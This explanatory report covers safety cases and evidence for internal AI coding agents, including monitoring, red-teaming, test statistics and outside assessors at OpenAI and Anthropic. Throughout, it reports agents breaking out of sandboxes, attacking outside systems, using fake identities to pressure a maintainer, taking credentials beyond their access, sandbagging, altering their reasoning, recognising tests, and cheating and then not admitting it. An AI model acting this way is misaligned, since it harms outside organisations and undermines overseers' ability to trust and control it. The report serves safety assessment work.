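|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the agent needs at least three hours to reach a system outside its limits | Red teams use this checkpoint, without its refusals, to attack a copy of the setup; their fastest success takes six hours | Each session starts afresh, without help from other agents | A faster escape in any test, or signs that agents leave each other notes |
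| Inclination: the agent respects its limits even when they stop it finishing a task | Tests with impossible tasks, a search of training records for rewarded break-ins, and transcripts of earlier internal use | The agent behaves in real work as it does in tests | One deliberate attempt to get past a limit, even if it fails |
| Containment: nothing the agent sends or writes takes effect outside its limits without approval | A check of all connections before each session, red-teaming that gives the agent control of one component at a time, and records of code reviews | The list of connections is complete, and engineers read the changes they approve | An unlisted connection, an unrepaired flaw in a shared service, or a change that went live without review |
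| Timely detection: the company stops a break-out within about an hour of the monitors noticing it | Unannounced drills, some at night, using misbehaviour the monitors' builders have not seen | A break-out leaves signs, and the agent cannot alter the alerts | A failed drill, or any change an agent makes to the monitoring |

The capability claim is about how long an attack would take, because a company can no longer credibly say that a frontier coding agent lacks the skill to attack a network. OpenAI's agents got through every layer of its rebuilt research environment. OpenAI also treats a single capability test result as a lower bound, since better tools or instructions may improve the same model's performance. The company in the example therefore halves the red teams' best time, from six hours to three.

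Three hours is long enough for the detection claim to hold. Once the monitors detect suspicious activity, OpenAI's limits allow 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to respond. Even if the monitors check a session only every 30 minutes, the company would stop the agent well within three hours. The case would fail if the red teams had escaped in one hour, the time OpenAI's long-running model took to find a weakness in its sandbox. The company would then have to strengthen the sandbox or respond faster before approving the plan. The detection claim also requires a way to cut off an employee's session, which Control Room may not provide.

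The inclination claim is the hardest to support. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI that would suit this part of the case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them: training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, the model has not attempted it during internal use, and the model's reasoning would reveal any attempt. A company could satisfy all four and still be wrong about the model's inclinations if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The table therefore includes records of real work as well as test results.

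Containment has to prevent harms that take seconds, because no monitor can respond in time. Restricting the agent to reading websites is not quite enough, since the agent can put a stolen password in the address of a page it requests. The company's server has to accept only addresses from a fixed list and reject any with added text.

The agent's code also crosses the boundary legitimately once an engineer approves it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues use the case to show that a single accepted change can do severe harm without any hacking or concealment. A network rule would not have stopped the update. The containment claim therefore needs records showing that engineers really review the agent's changes, and the company should release those changes to a few machines first.

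Although the top claim states that the agent "will not" cause harm, the three leaders are accepting a small probability that it will. Suppose each engineer starts five sessions a day for 65 working days, which makes 65,000 sessions. The agent attempts a break-out in one session in 100,000, containment fails in one attempt in 100, and detection comes too late in one case in ten. The probability of serious harm is then about

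65,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00065

or one in 1,540. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If an agent that can defeat the containment also evades the monitors half the time, the risk is five times as high, about one in 308. Writing the sum out lets the leaders argue about a specific number, such as the one in 100,000, which a few hundred test sessions could not establish.

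With 0.65 expected attempts over the three months, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48%. The company has promised to withdraw approval after one deliberate attempt, so there is nearly an even chance that it will have to take the agent away from 200 engineers before the period ends. If managers are not prepared to do that, they should say so when they approve the case, because making an exception after the first attempt would remove the main protection that the inclination claim offers.

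### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, accept the use of safety cases for AI but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without most of the method. Advocates justify AI safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. That record gives no reason to trust AI safety cases if the techniques behind it do not carry over.

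Feakins and colleagues' main example is timing. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases usually come at the end of development, when a developer reports that its tests found no dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this problem because they begin with the training tasks and the graders. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the next. The July attack supports this objection, because a reviewer who looked only at the test setup would have missed the training that had rewarded attempts to probe computer systems.

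They also found gaps in how AI researchers build the arguments. In one template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without any explanation of why those tests are enough. In the worked example, the corresponding step explains why six hours in a red-team exercise justifies a claim of three hours in real use. Without that explanation, a reader could accept both numbers and still not know whether the first supports the second.

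Another problem is deciding which harms count. One influential proposal from 2024 defined catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who should decide. Regulators and standards bodies have settled much of this in older industries, but AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds.

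Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment), offers a reply to many of these complaints. Research thorough enough to satisfy a mature industry could easily take decades, he argues, and AI is developing much faster than that. He wants companies to adopt rough safety practices early, then find and fix their flaws, as they do with their products. On this view, critics should pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often a company revises its framework and whether it eventually answers the open questions.

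Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods will probably work poorly for AI, because the systems are too complex and unpredictable. But if an early safety case fails, it can harm others who never agreed to the experiment, such as Hugging Face. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, says OpenAI assumes that its training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He would expect a company to train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with others. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it is limited and the company pays for it. Under that condition, Karnofsky's approach is easier to defend for a coding agent with narrow access than for a model that might do unlimited harm.

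### A safety case without a clear decision

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can go wrong when a company does not connect the argument to a decision. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

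Six reviewers, including Barrett, spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for making the argument and its tests public, and for avoiding the harder task of proving that the model was aligned. But they could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment or whether it was only research. They also found no definition of severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident.

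The case applied to "internal deployment", but it did not specify which teams would use the model or what for. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Safeguards that suit a small research team might be inadequate for a model that edits the code of those products. It was also unclear whether the case covered only the language model or its tools and memory too. Without these details, nobody could tell which uses the evidence justified.

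The reviewers wanted an explanation of what would make the case invalid. This matters especially for an argument from inability, because some of the abilities that would undermine it also make a model more useful, so a developer steadily weakens its safety case as it improves its product.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. Besides CrowdStrike, they cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, and both cases were accidents, so they don't prove that a model could deliberately sabotage a company without stealth. But they show that ordinary oversight sometimes lets a disastrous change through, and DeepMind had assumed that people under such oversight cannot cause severe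 harm.

DeepMind's publication was still useful, because outsiders could find these problems only by reading the argument. Many of the gaps look easy to close. DeepMind could have answered several of the objections with a page naming the users, the tools, the expiry date and the person responsible for the decision.

### Authors who want approval

A company that writes its own safety case usually hopes to use the model. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the argument, even when the people writing it are honest. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made. Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply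 that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

Their answer describes good practice but does not remove the incentive. One remedy is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. Barrett's team developed structured arguments of this kind, called "counter-cases", and OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose. For the coding agent, a dissenter might argue that engineers approve its changes after glancing at them for a few seconds, and cite the time stamps from the code reviews as evidence. Whoever wrote the safety case would then have to produce better evidence or withdraw the claim.

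A dissenter inside the company has to feel free to write such a report. In early October 2026, days after it published the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who is a co-author of the AI Security Institute's report on safety cases. The three warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

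Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, because OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make employees more cautious in their dissent reports, since they may be unsure which disclosures would get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that fear by letting dissenters report directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and by stating in advance what information the reports may include. Outside assessors would depend less on OpenAI's goodwill for their careers, though they would still need its permission to see the evidence.

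## How much test evidence a claim of no harm needs

Suppose a company tests its coding agent in 300 sessions and the agent never attempts a break-out. The company has learned that attempts are not common, but it can't conclude that they are rare, because an agent that averages one attempt per 500 sessions would still pass the test more than half the time.

### What a clean record can rule out

Assume that every run has the same unknown probability p of failure, and that no run affects another. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

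p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in n runs raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need over 50% more runs to make the same claim.

Whether a given bound is good enough depends on how much the company uses the model. The table assumes 30,000 runs a day.

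| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 300 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Three a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | One every three days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | One every 33 days |

Three failures a day might be acceptable if a failure is a program that doesn't compile, but not if it is a break-in at another company. To show that the expected number of failures is below one, a company has to test about three times as many runs as it plans to carry out. The three-month plan for the coding agent assumed one attempted break-out in 100,000 sessions. Testing alone could support that figure only with 300,000 test sessions without an attempt, and the plan covers 65,000 sessions in total.

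Engineers who certify safety-critical software ran into this limit decades ago. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Confidence in a much longer failure-free period requires other evidence, for example about the program's design. They doubted that such evidence could justify the extreme reliability that some industries were claiming.

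The same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined software for tasks such as flight control, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered reducing the testing needed by combining several less reliable parts. As with sandbox layers, this works only if the failures are independent. Suppose tests show that an agent attempts a break-out in fewer than one run in 1,000, and that containment fails in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. Each claim needs about 3,000 clean trials. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million after 6,000 trials instead of three million. But testing for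 independence precisely enough takes about as much work as testing the whole system.

AI companies can't avoid needing a lot of evidence by choosing a modest target. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an illustrative example in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below that level would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

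### Why 1,200 runs can count as two

The 3/n rule also assumes that each run adds new information. Runs of one model share the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses. They often share instructions and tools too, and agents that can communicate may copy each other's behaviour, as hundreds did during the July attack.

Survey researchers have a formula for this problem. If n runs fall into clusters of m runs each, and r is the correlation between results within a cluster, the runs carry about as much information as

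n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. A correlation of zero means that one run's result is no guide to the others in its cluster, and a correlation of one means that they all turn out the same way. For 1,200 agents in a single cluster with r = 0.5, the formula gives 1,200 / 600.5, or about two. If all of them behaved well, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 78%.

Adding agents to that cluster would barely help, since a single cluster never carries more information than 1/r independent runs. If the company instead divides the same 1,200 runs among 120 unconnected environments with different tasks, ten runs in each, they count as about 218 independent runs, even if the correlation within each environment stays at 0.5. Nobody has published a reliable value of r for AI agents, and it probably varies with the kind of failure. A company should therefore report how many separate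 tasks and environments it used along with the number of runs.

Correlation also changes when the failures happen. At 30,000 runs a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 might mean three failures every day, or none for most of the year and then about 1,100 in one day, when a new flaw or a message spreads among the agents. If such bursts come at random about once a year, any given 100 days have a 76% chance of passing without a failure. The company would then count three million clean runs and claim a failure rate below one in a million, when the true average is a hundred times higher.

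### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published two sets of results on agents that attack outside systems, one of which it obtained by accident. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts in total to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

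According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard measure of uncertainty in a proportion) of about 4.5% to 14.4%. This rate combines models that differed widely. AISI counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were in a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

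| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The five models with clean records averaged about nine runs each. By the exact formula, nine clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 28%, so these models may be no better behaved than Mythos 5.

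The intervals understate the uncertainty because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and gave instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained campaign.

The setup also encouraged the behaviour. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so the setup doesn't fully explain it.

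AISI then tested for the behaviour deliberately. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which language models simulated the whole environment, so an agent could not affect anything real. The scenarios were difficult cyber exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on. AISI ran them on GPT-6 Astra before its release, again without the cyber classifiers.

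Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of runs. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

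### Why neither result is a deployment failure rate

In both tests AISI removed safeguards and gave agents hard hacking tasks, which are very different from most employees' requests. The rate also depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives earlier counts from AISI's simulation, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

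A company's overall failure rate is a sum over all the situations its agents encounter:

overall rate = sum of (share of runs in a situation × failure rate in that situation)

AISI measured the failure rate in one kind of situation, but nobody has published how often internal agents encounter it. If one run in 10,000 resembled AISI's simulation and Astra failed in 29.2% of those, a company with 30,000 runs a day would have almost one attack a day. If only one run in a million resembled the simulation, the company would have one attack about every 114 days. Other situations would add failures, and the company's safeguards would stop some of the attacks.

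Which of two models looks safer can depend on the situation tested. Astra did much worse than Sol in AISI's simulation. In another test, OpenAI gave both models the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack, and planted a shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test covered only two planted services.

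OpenAI has also run a simulation much closer to employees' work. It took 54,218 past internal Codex tasks, kept the earlier conversation in each one fixed, and had Astra and Sol each generate a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded the severity of their behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. When one user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

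Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. At 30,000 tasks a day, Astra's rate would produce about 19 such flags daily. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. But zero flags in 54,218 tasks only gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate, so at 30,000 tasks a day there could still be more than one level 4 case daily.

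*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to using such counts from everyday tasks to support broad claims about alignment, and criticizes Anthropic for the same practice. The objection is fair for rare and deliberate harm, which ordinary coding work may never trigger. The counts are still good evidence for the narrower claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in ordinary coding work.

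### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would at work, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. In 2025 Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

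By 2026, models often mentioned without being asked that they might be in a test. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. At a very high reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples had signs in the written reasoning that the model recognised the test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, because recognition was so frequent and testing time so short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The problem has grown since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

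Suppose a model recognises half of its tests at random and always behaves well in those. Then only 500 of 1,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. More tests would solve that, but they would not help if the model recognises exactly the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, because it could then pass any number of them.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, if it attacks a target because it believes the target is fake. Astra frequently considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. Even if this suspicion explains many of the attacks, the result is not reassuring, because models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before some of the real incidents of 2026.

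The best available remedy is to build tests from real work and check how convincing they are. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original employee traffic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session, it chose Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol showed signs of recognizing a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

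That filter catches a model's recognition of a test only if the model writes it down. In another OpenAI test, Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The absence of suspicious remarks is therefore weaker evidence that a newer model didn't recognize a test. Environments can also contain clues that their builders overlook. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running the test, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

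Records of real internal use avoid the problem of artificial tests. But a company can get them only by exposing its systems to the model, and the records include only the misbehaviour that monitors or staff detect. A model that suspects every situation is a test might also behave well throughout the first months of real use.

### Checkpoints that change after the test

A test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested and may not hold for later ones. Astra's ability to control its written reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not established why. A test early in that training would have made the finished model seem easier to monitor than it is.

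Changes between released versions are just as hard to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. OpenAI also found that the newer model was easier to talk into complying with harmful requests, which OpenAI then partly corrected. A company that relied on the GPT-6 Astra results would have missed both changes.

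Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs restarts at zero with each new checkpoint. At 30,000 runs a day, a company needs 100 days to collect the three million clean runs that would support a bound of one in a million on the rate of harm. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, so a model could be obsolete before it had that many clean runs.

The practical remedy is to repeat a fixed set of tests on the exact checkpoint that staff will use, then widen access in stages. OpenAI did both for Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before internal use and then went through a period of restricted deployment before becoming more widely available as a coding agent.

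Repeated tests catch large changes but can easily miss small ones. Suppose a new checkpoint fails in 2 of every 1,000 runs, twice the rate of the old one. A test of 500 runs would show no failures 37% of the time for the new checkpoint and 61% of the time for the old one, so a clean result would hardly distinguish them. The company would need about 23,500 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

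One response is to reuse some of the evidence from the earlier checkpoint and argue that the new one is similar enough. That argument is stronger after a brief correction to one behaviour than after weeks of further reinforcement learning. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how similar two checkpoints are in the ways that matter for safety.

### Attacks that the testers did not find

A successful break-out in a red-team exercise proves that the sandbox has a hole, but even a hundred failed attempts show only that the attackers did not find one with the time and tools they had.

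Tests on AISI's Zero Energy range showed the difference in December 2026. AISI spent five months building this simulated company network with outside security experts, and did not plant a route for attackers to find. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, so the network would have looked secure if testing had stopped there.

GPT-6 Astra then gained the target password data in every run it completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 attempts. That result supports a claim that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time, by the same formula that limits the possible failure rate when tests find no failures. A few runs can therefore establish that an attack works, although millions may be needed to show that something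 almost never happens.

The builders also overlooked a fault in their range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and skip a stage of the intended attack. In addition, no security staff were watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the models ran without their safeguards. The exercise therefore does not show that Astra could break into a well-defended company unnoticed.

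A company can make failed attacks more informative by using a version of its strongest model that doesn't refuse, giving it plenty of computing power, and bringing in people who use different methods. Computing power matters because AISI has found that raising the limit on it changes how capable an agent appears. Relying only on models would be risky. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on such work and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

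With two separate teams, the company can even estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are half of the total. The estimate is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about five undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations when they can't catch every animal. The method assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and this overlap will make the estimate of remaining flaws too low. The estimate also excludes flaws that only a more capable attacker would recognise.

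Testers face the same difficulty with a model's behaviour. AISI designed its supply-chain simulation after seeing agents attempt such an attack in reality. It considers past incidents a valuable guide for new tests, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent, open technical problem.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence for or against the claim that an internal model will not harm outside networks, with the strongest first.

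| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed break-out or unsanctioned attack | The harm is possible in that setup | How often it would happen in normal use |
| A check that the agent has no route to outside systems, backed by attacks on each component | A whole class of harm is out of reach for attackers of that ability | Unknown flaws and later changes to the setup |
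| A long, monitored record of real use by one checkpoint | An upper limit on the failures that monitors can see | Hidden failures, sudden bursts and unfamiliar situations |
| Simulated deployment on past tasks | Which of two models behaves better in ordinary work | Rare failures and those that build up over a long session |
| Failed red-team attacks | These attackers found no way through with their time and tools | What a stronger or better-funded attacker would find |
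| Clean results in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour | The failure is not common in those situations | Other situations, and whether the model recognised the test |
| The model's own account of its behaviour | Where investigators might look | Whether the account is true |

Isolation supports a claim of no harm better than a record of good behaviour does, because it does not depend on the model behaving well. An agent with no connection to outside systems is equally restricted on every run, and so is the next checkpoint unless it can find a flaw in the isolation that attackers missed during testing. A company can't fully isolate an employee's agent, so it has to combine narrow access with a record of monitored use, and expand access only as fast as the record grows.

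A model's own account of what it did ranks last as evidence because models are often wrong or dishonest about their actions. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes that the models often failed to admit cheating when testers questioned them afterwards.

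## How outsiders can check a developer's claims

A company holds nearly all the evidence about its own internal models, so outsiders depend on what it lets them see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three main functions of outside assessments, including confirmation and robustness. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, while in a robustness assessment they use their own methods. Both kinds of assessment require access to material that companies normally keep secret.

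### What a checker has to establish

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent has harmed no outside network while employees used it. To check this, an outsider would have to establish which models the company was running, what they could reach, which safeguards were on, and whether the records are complete.

The software that runs the models records which weights it has loaded, and a service such as OpenAI's Control Room lists research jobs. The company holds both records, and each leaves out anything that runs outside the system that produces it. In July, OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint even while it was trying to shut down one family of models.

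The evidence of what a model can access is the network rules, the list of credentials and the connection logs. The company holds most of it, and its cloud suppliers may hold some. Written rules show only what engineers intended, so a checker would have to try connections from inside the sandbox as well as read the rules. On paper, for example, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July.

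The company holds the evidence about its safeguards, which includes monitor settings, past alerts and the safety case. This evidence can mislead if the safeguards exist but were off for the jobs that mattered, as OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were during the July test. A checker should therefore see the settings for each job, and could stage a harmless violation to check whether it triggers an alert.

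Good test results can mislead too. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. He argues that outsiders need training data and test logs to tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test for shutdown resistance.

The completeness of a developer's review is the hardest thing to establish. After the July attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company had missed a set of sessions, which contained a fourth incident from January. Outsiders can't tell from the number of sessions reviewed what the reviewers left out.

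Some records are outside the company's control, so the developer cannot edit them. Hugging Face had its own logs of the July attack, and Transluce found traces of other OpenAI agents on public websites. Such records cover only activity that reached somebody else's system and left a trace there.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company and has access to its models, records and staff. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment. The table combines ITPro's account with the terms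 that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
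| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of the monitors may follow | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | No public results about internal-only models |
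| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal computations to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a public definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm. Readers will know roughly where evidence is missing, but not what it would have shown.

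Employees whom OpenAI has not approved cannot speak freely to Apollo. If one approaches the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished report by the US broadcaster NPR. This rule is most likely to deter an employee who wants to report a hidden problem, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

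Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Chat records could show that staff had noticed a warning and disregarded it, which a formal report might omit. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, believes OpenAI is quietly withdrawing Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

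Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's task is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. thezvi calls the four assessors good choices but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The published tasks mostly concern how models behave and whether tests and monitors would reveal that behaviour. None involves confirming which models OpenAI is running or whether its records are complete.

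### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's terms are broader. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

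METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier can publish freely but see less than METR does.

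The main difference from OpenAI's arrangement is that METR's team at Anthropic can see anything the agreement doesn't exclude, while an OpenAI assessor sees only what the agreement lists. METR's team could therefore find a problem that nobody had anticipated when the two sides signed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks, although Anthropic chose METR and a bank can't choose its regulator.

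According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate the company's break-ins and gave it transcripts from outside the incident period.

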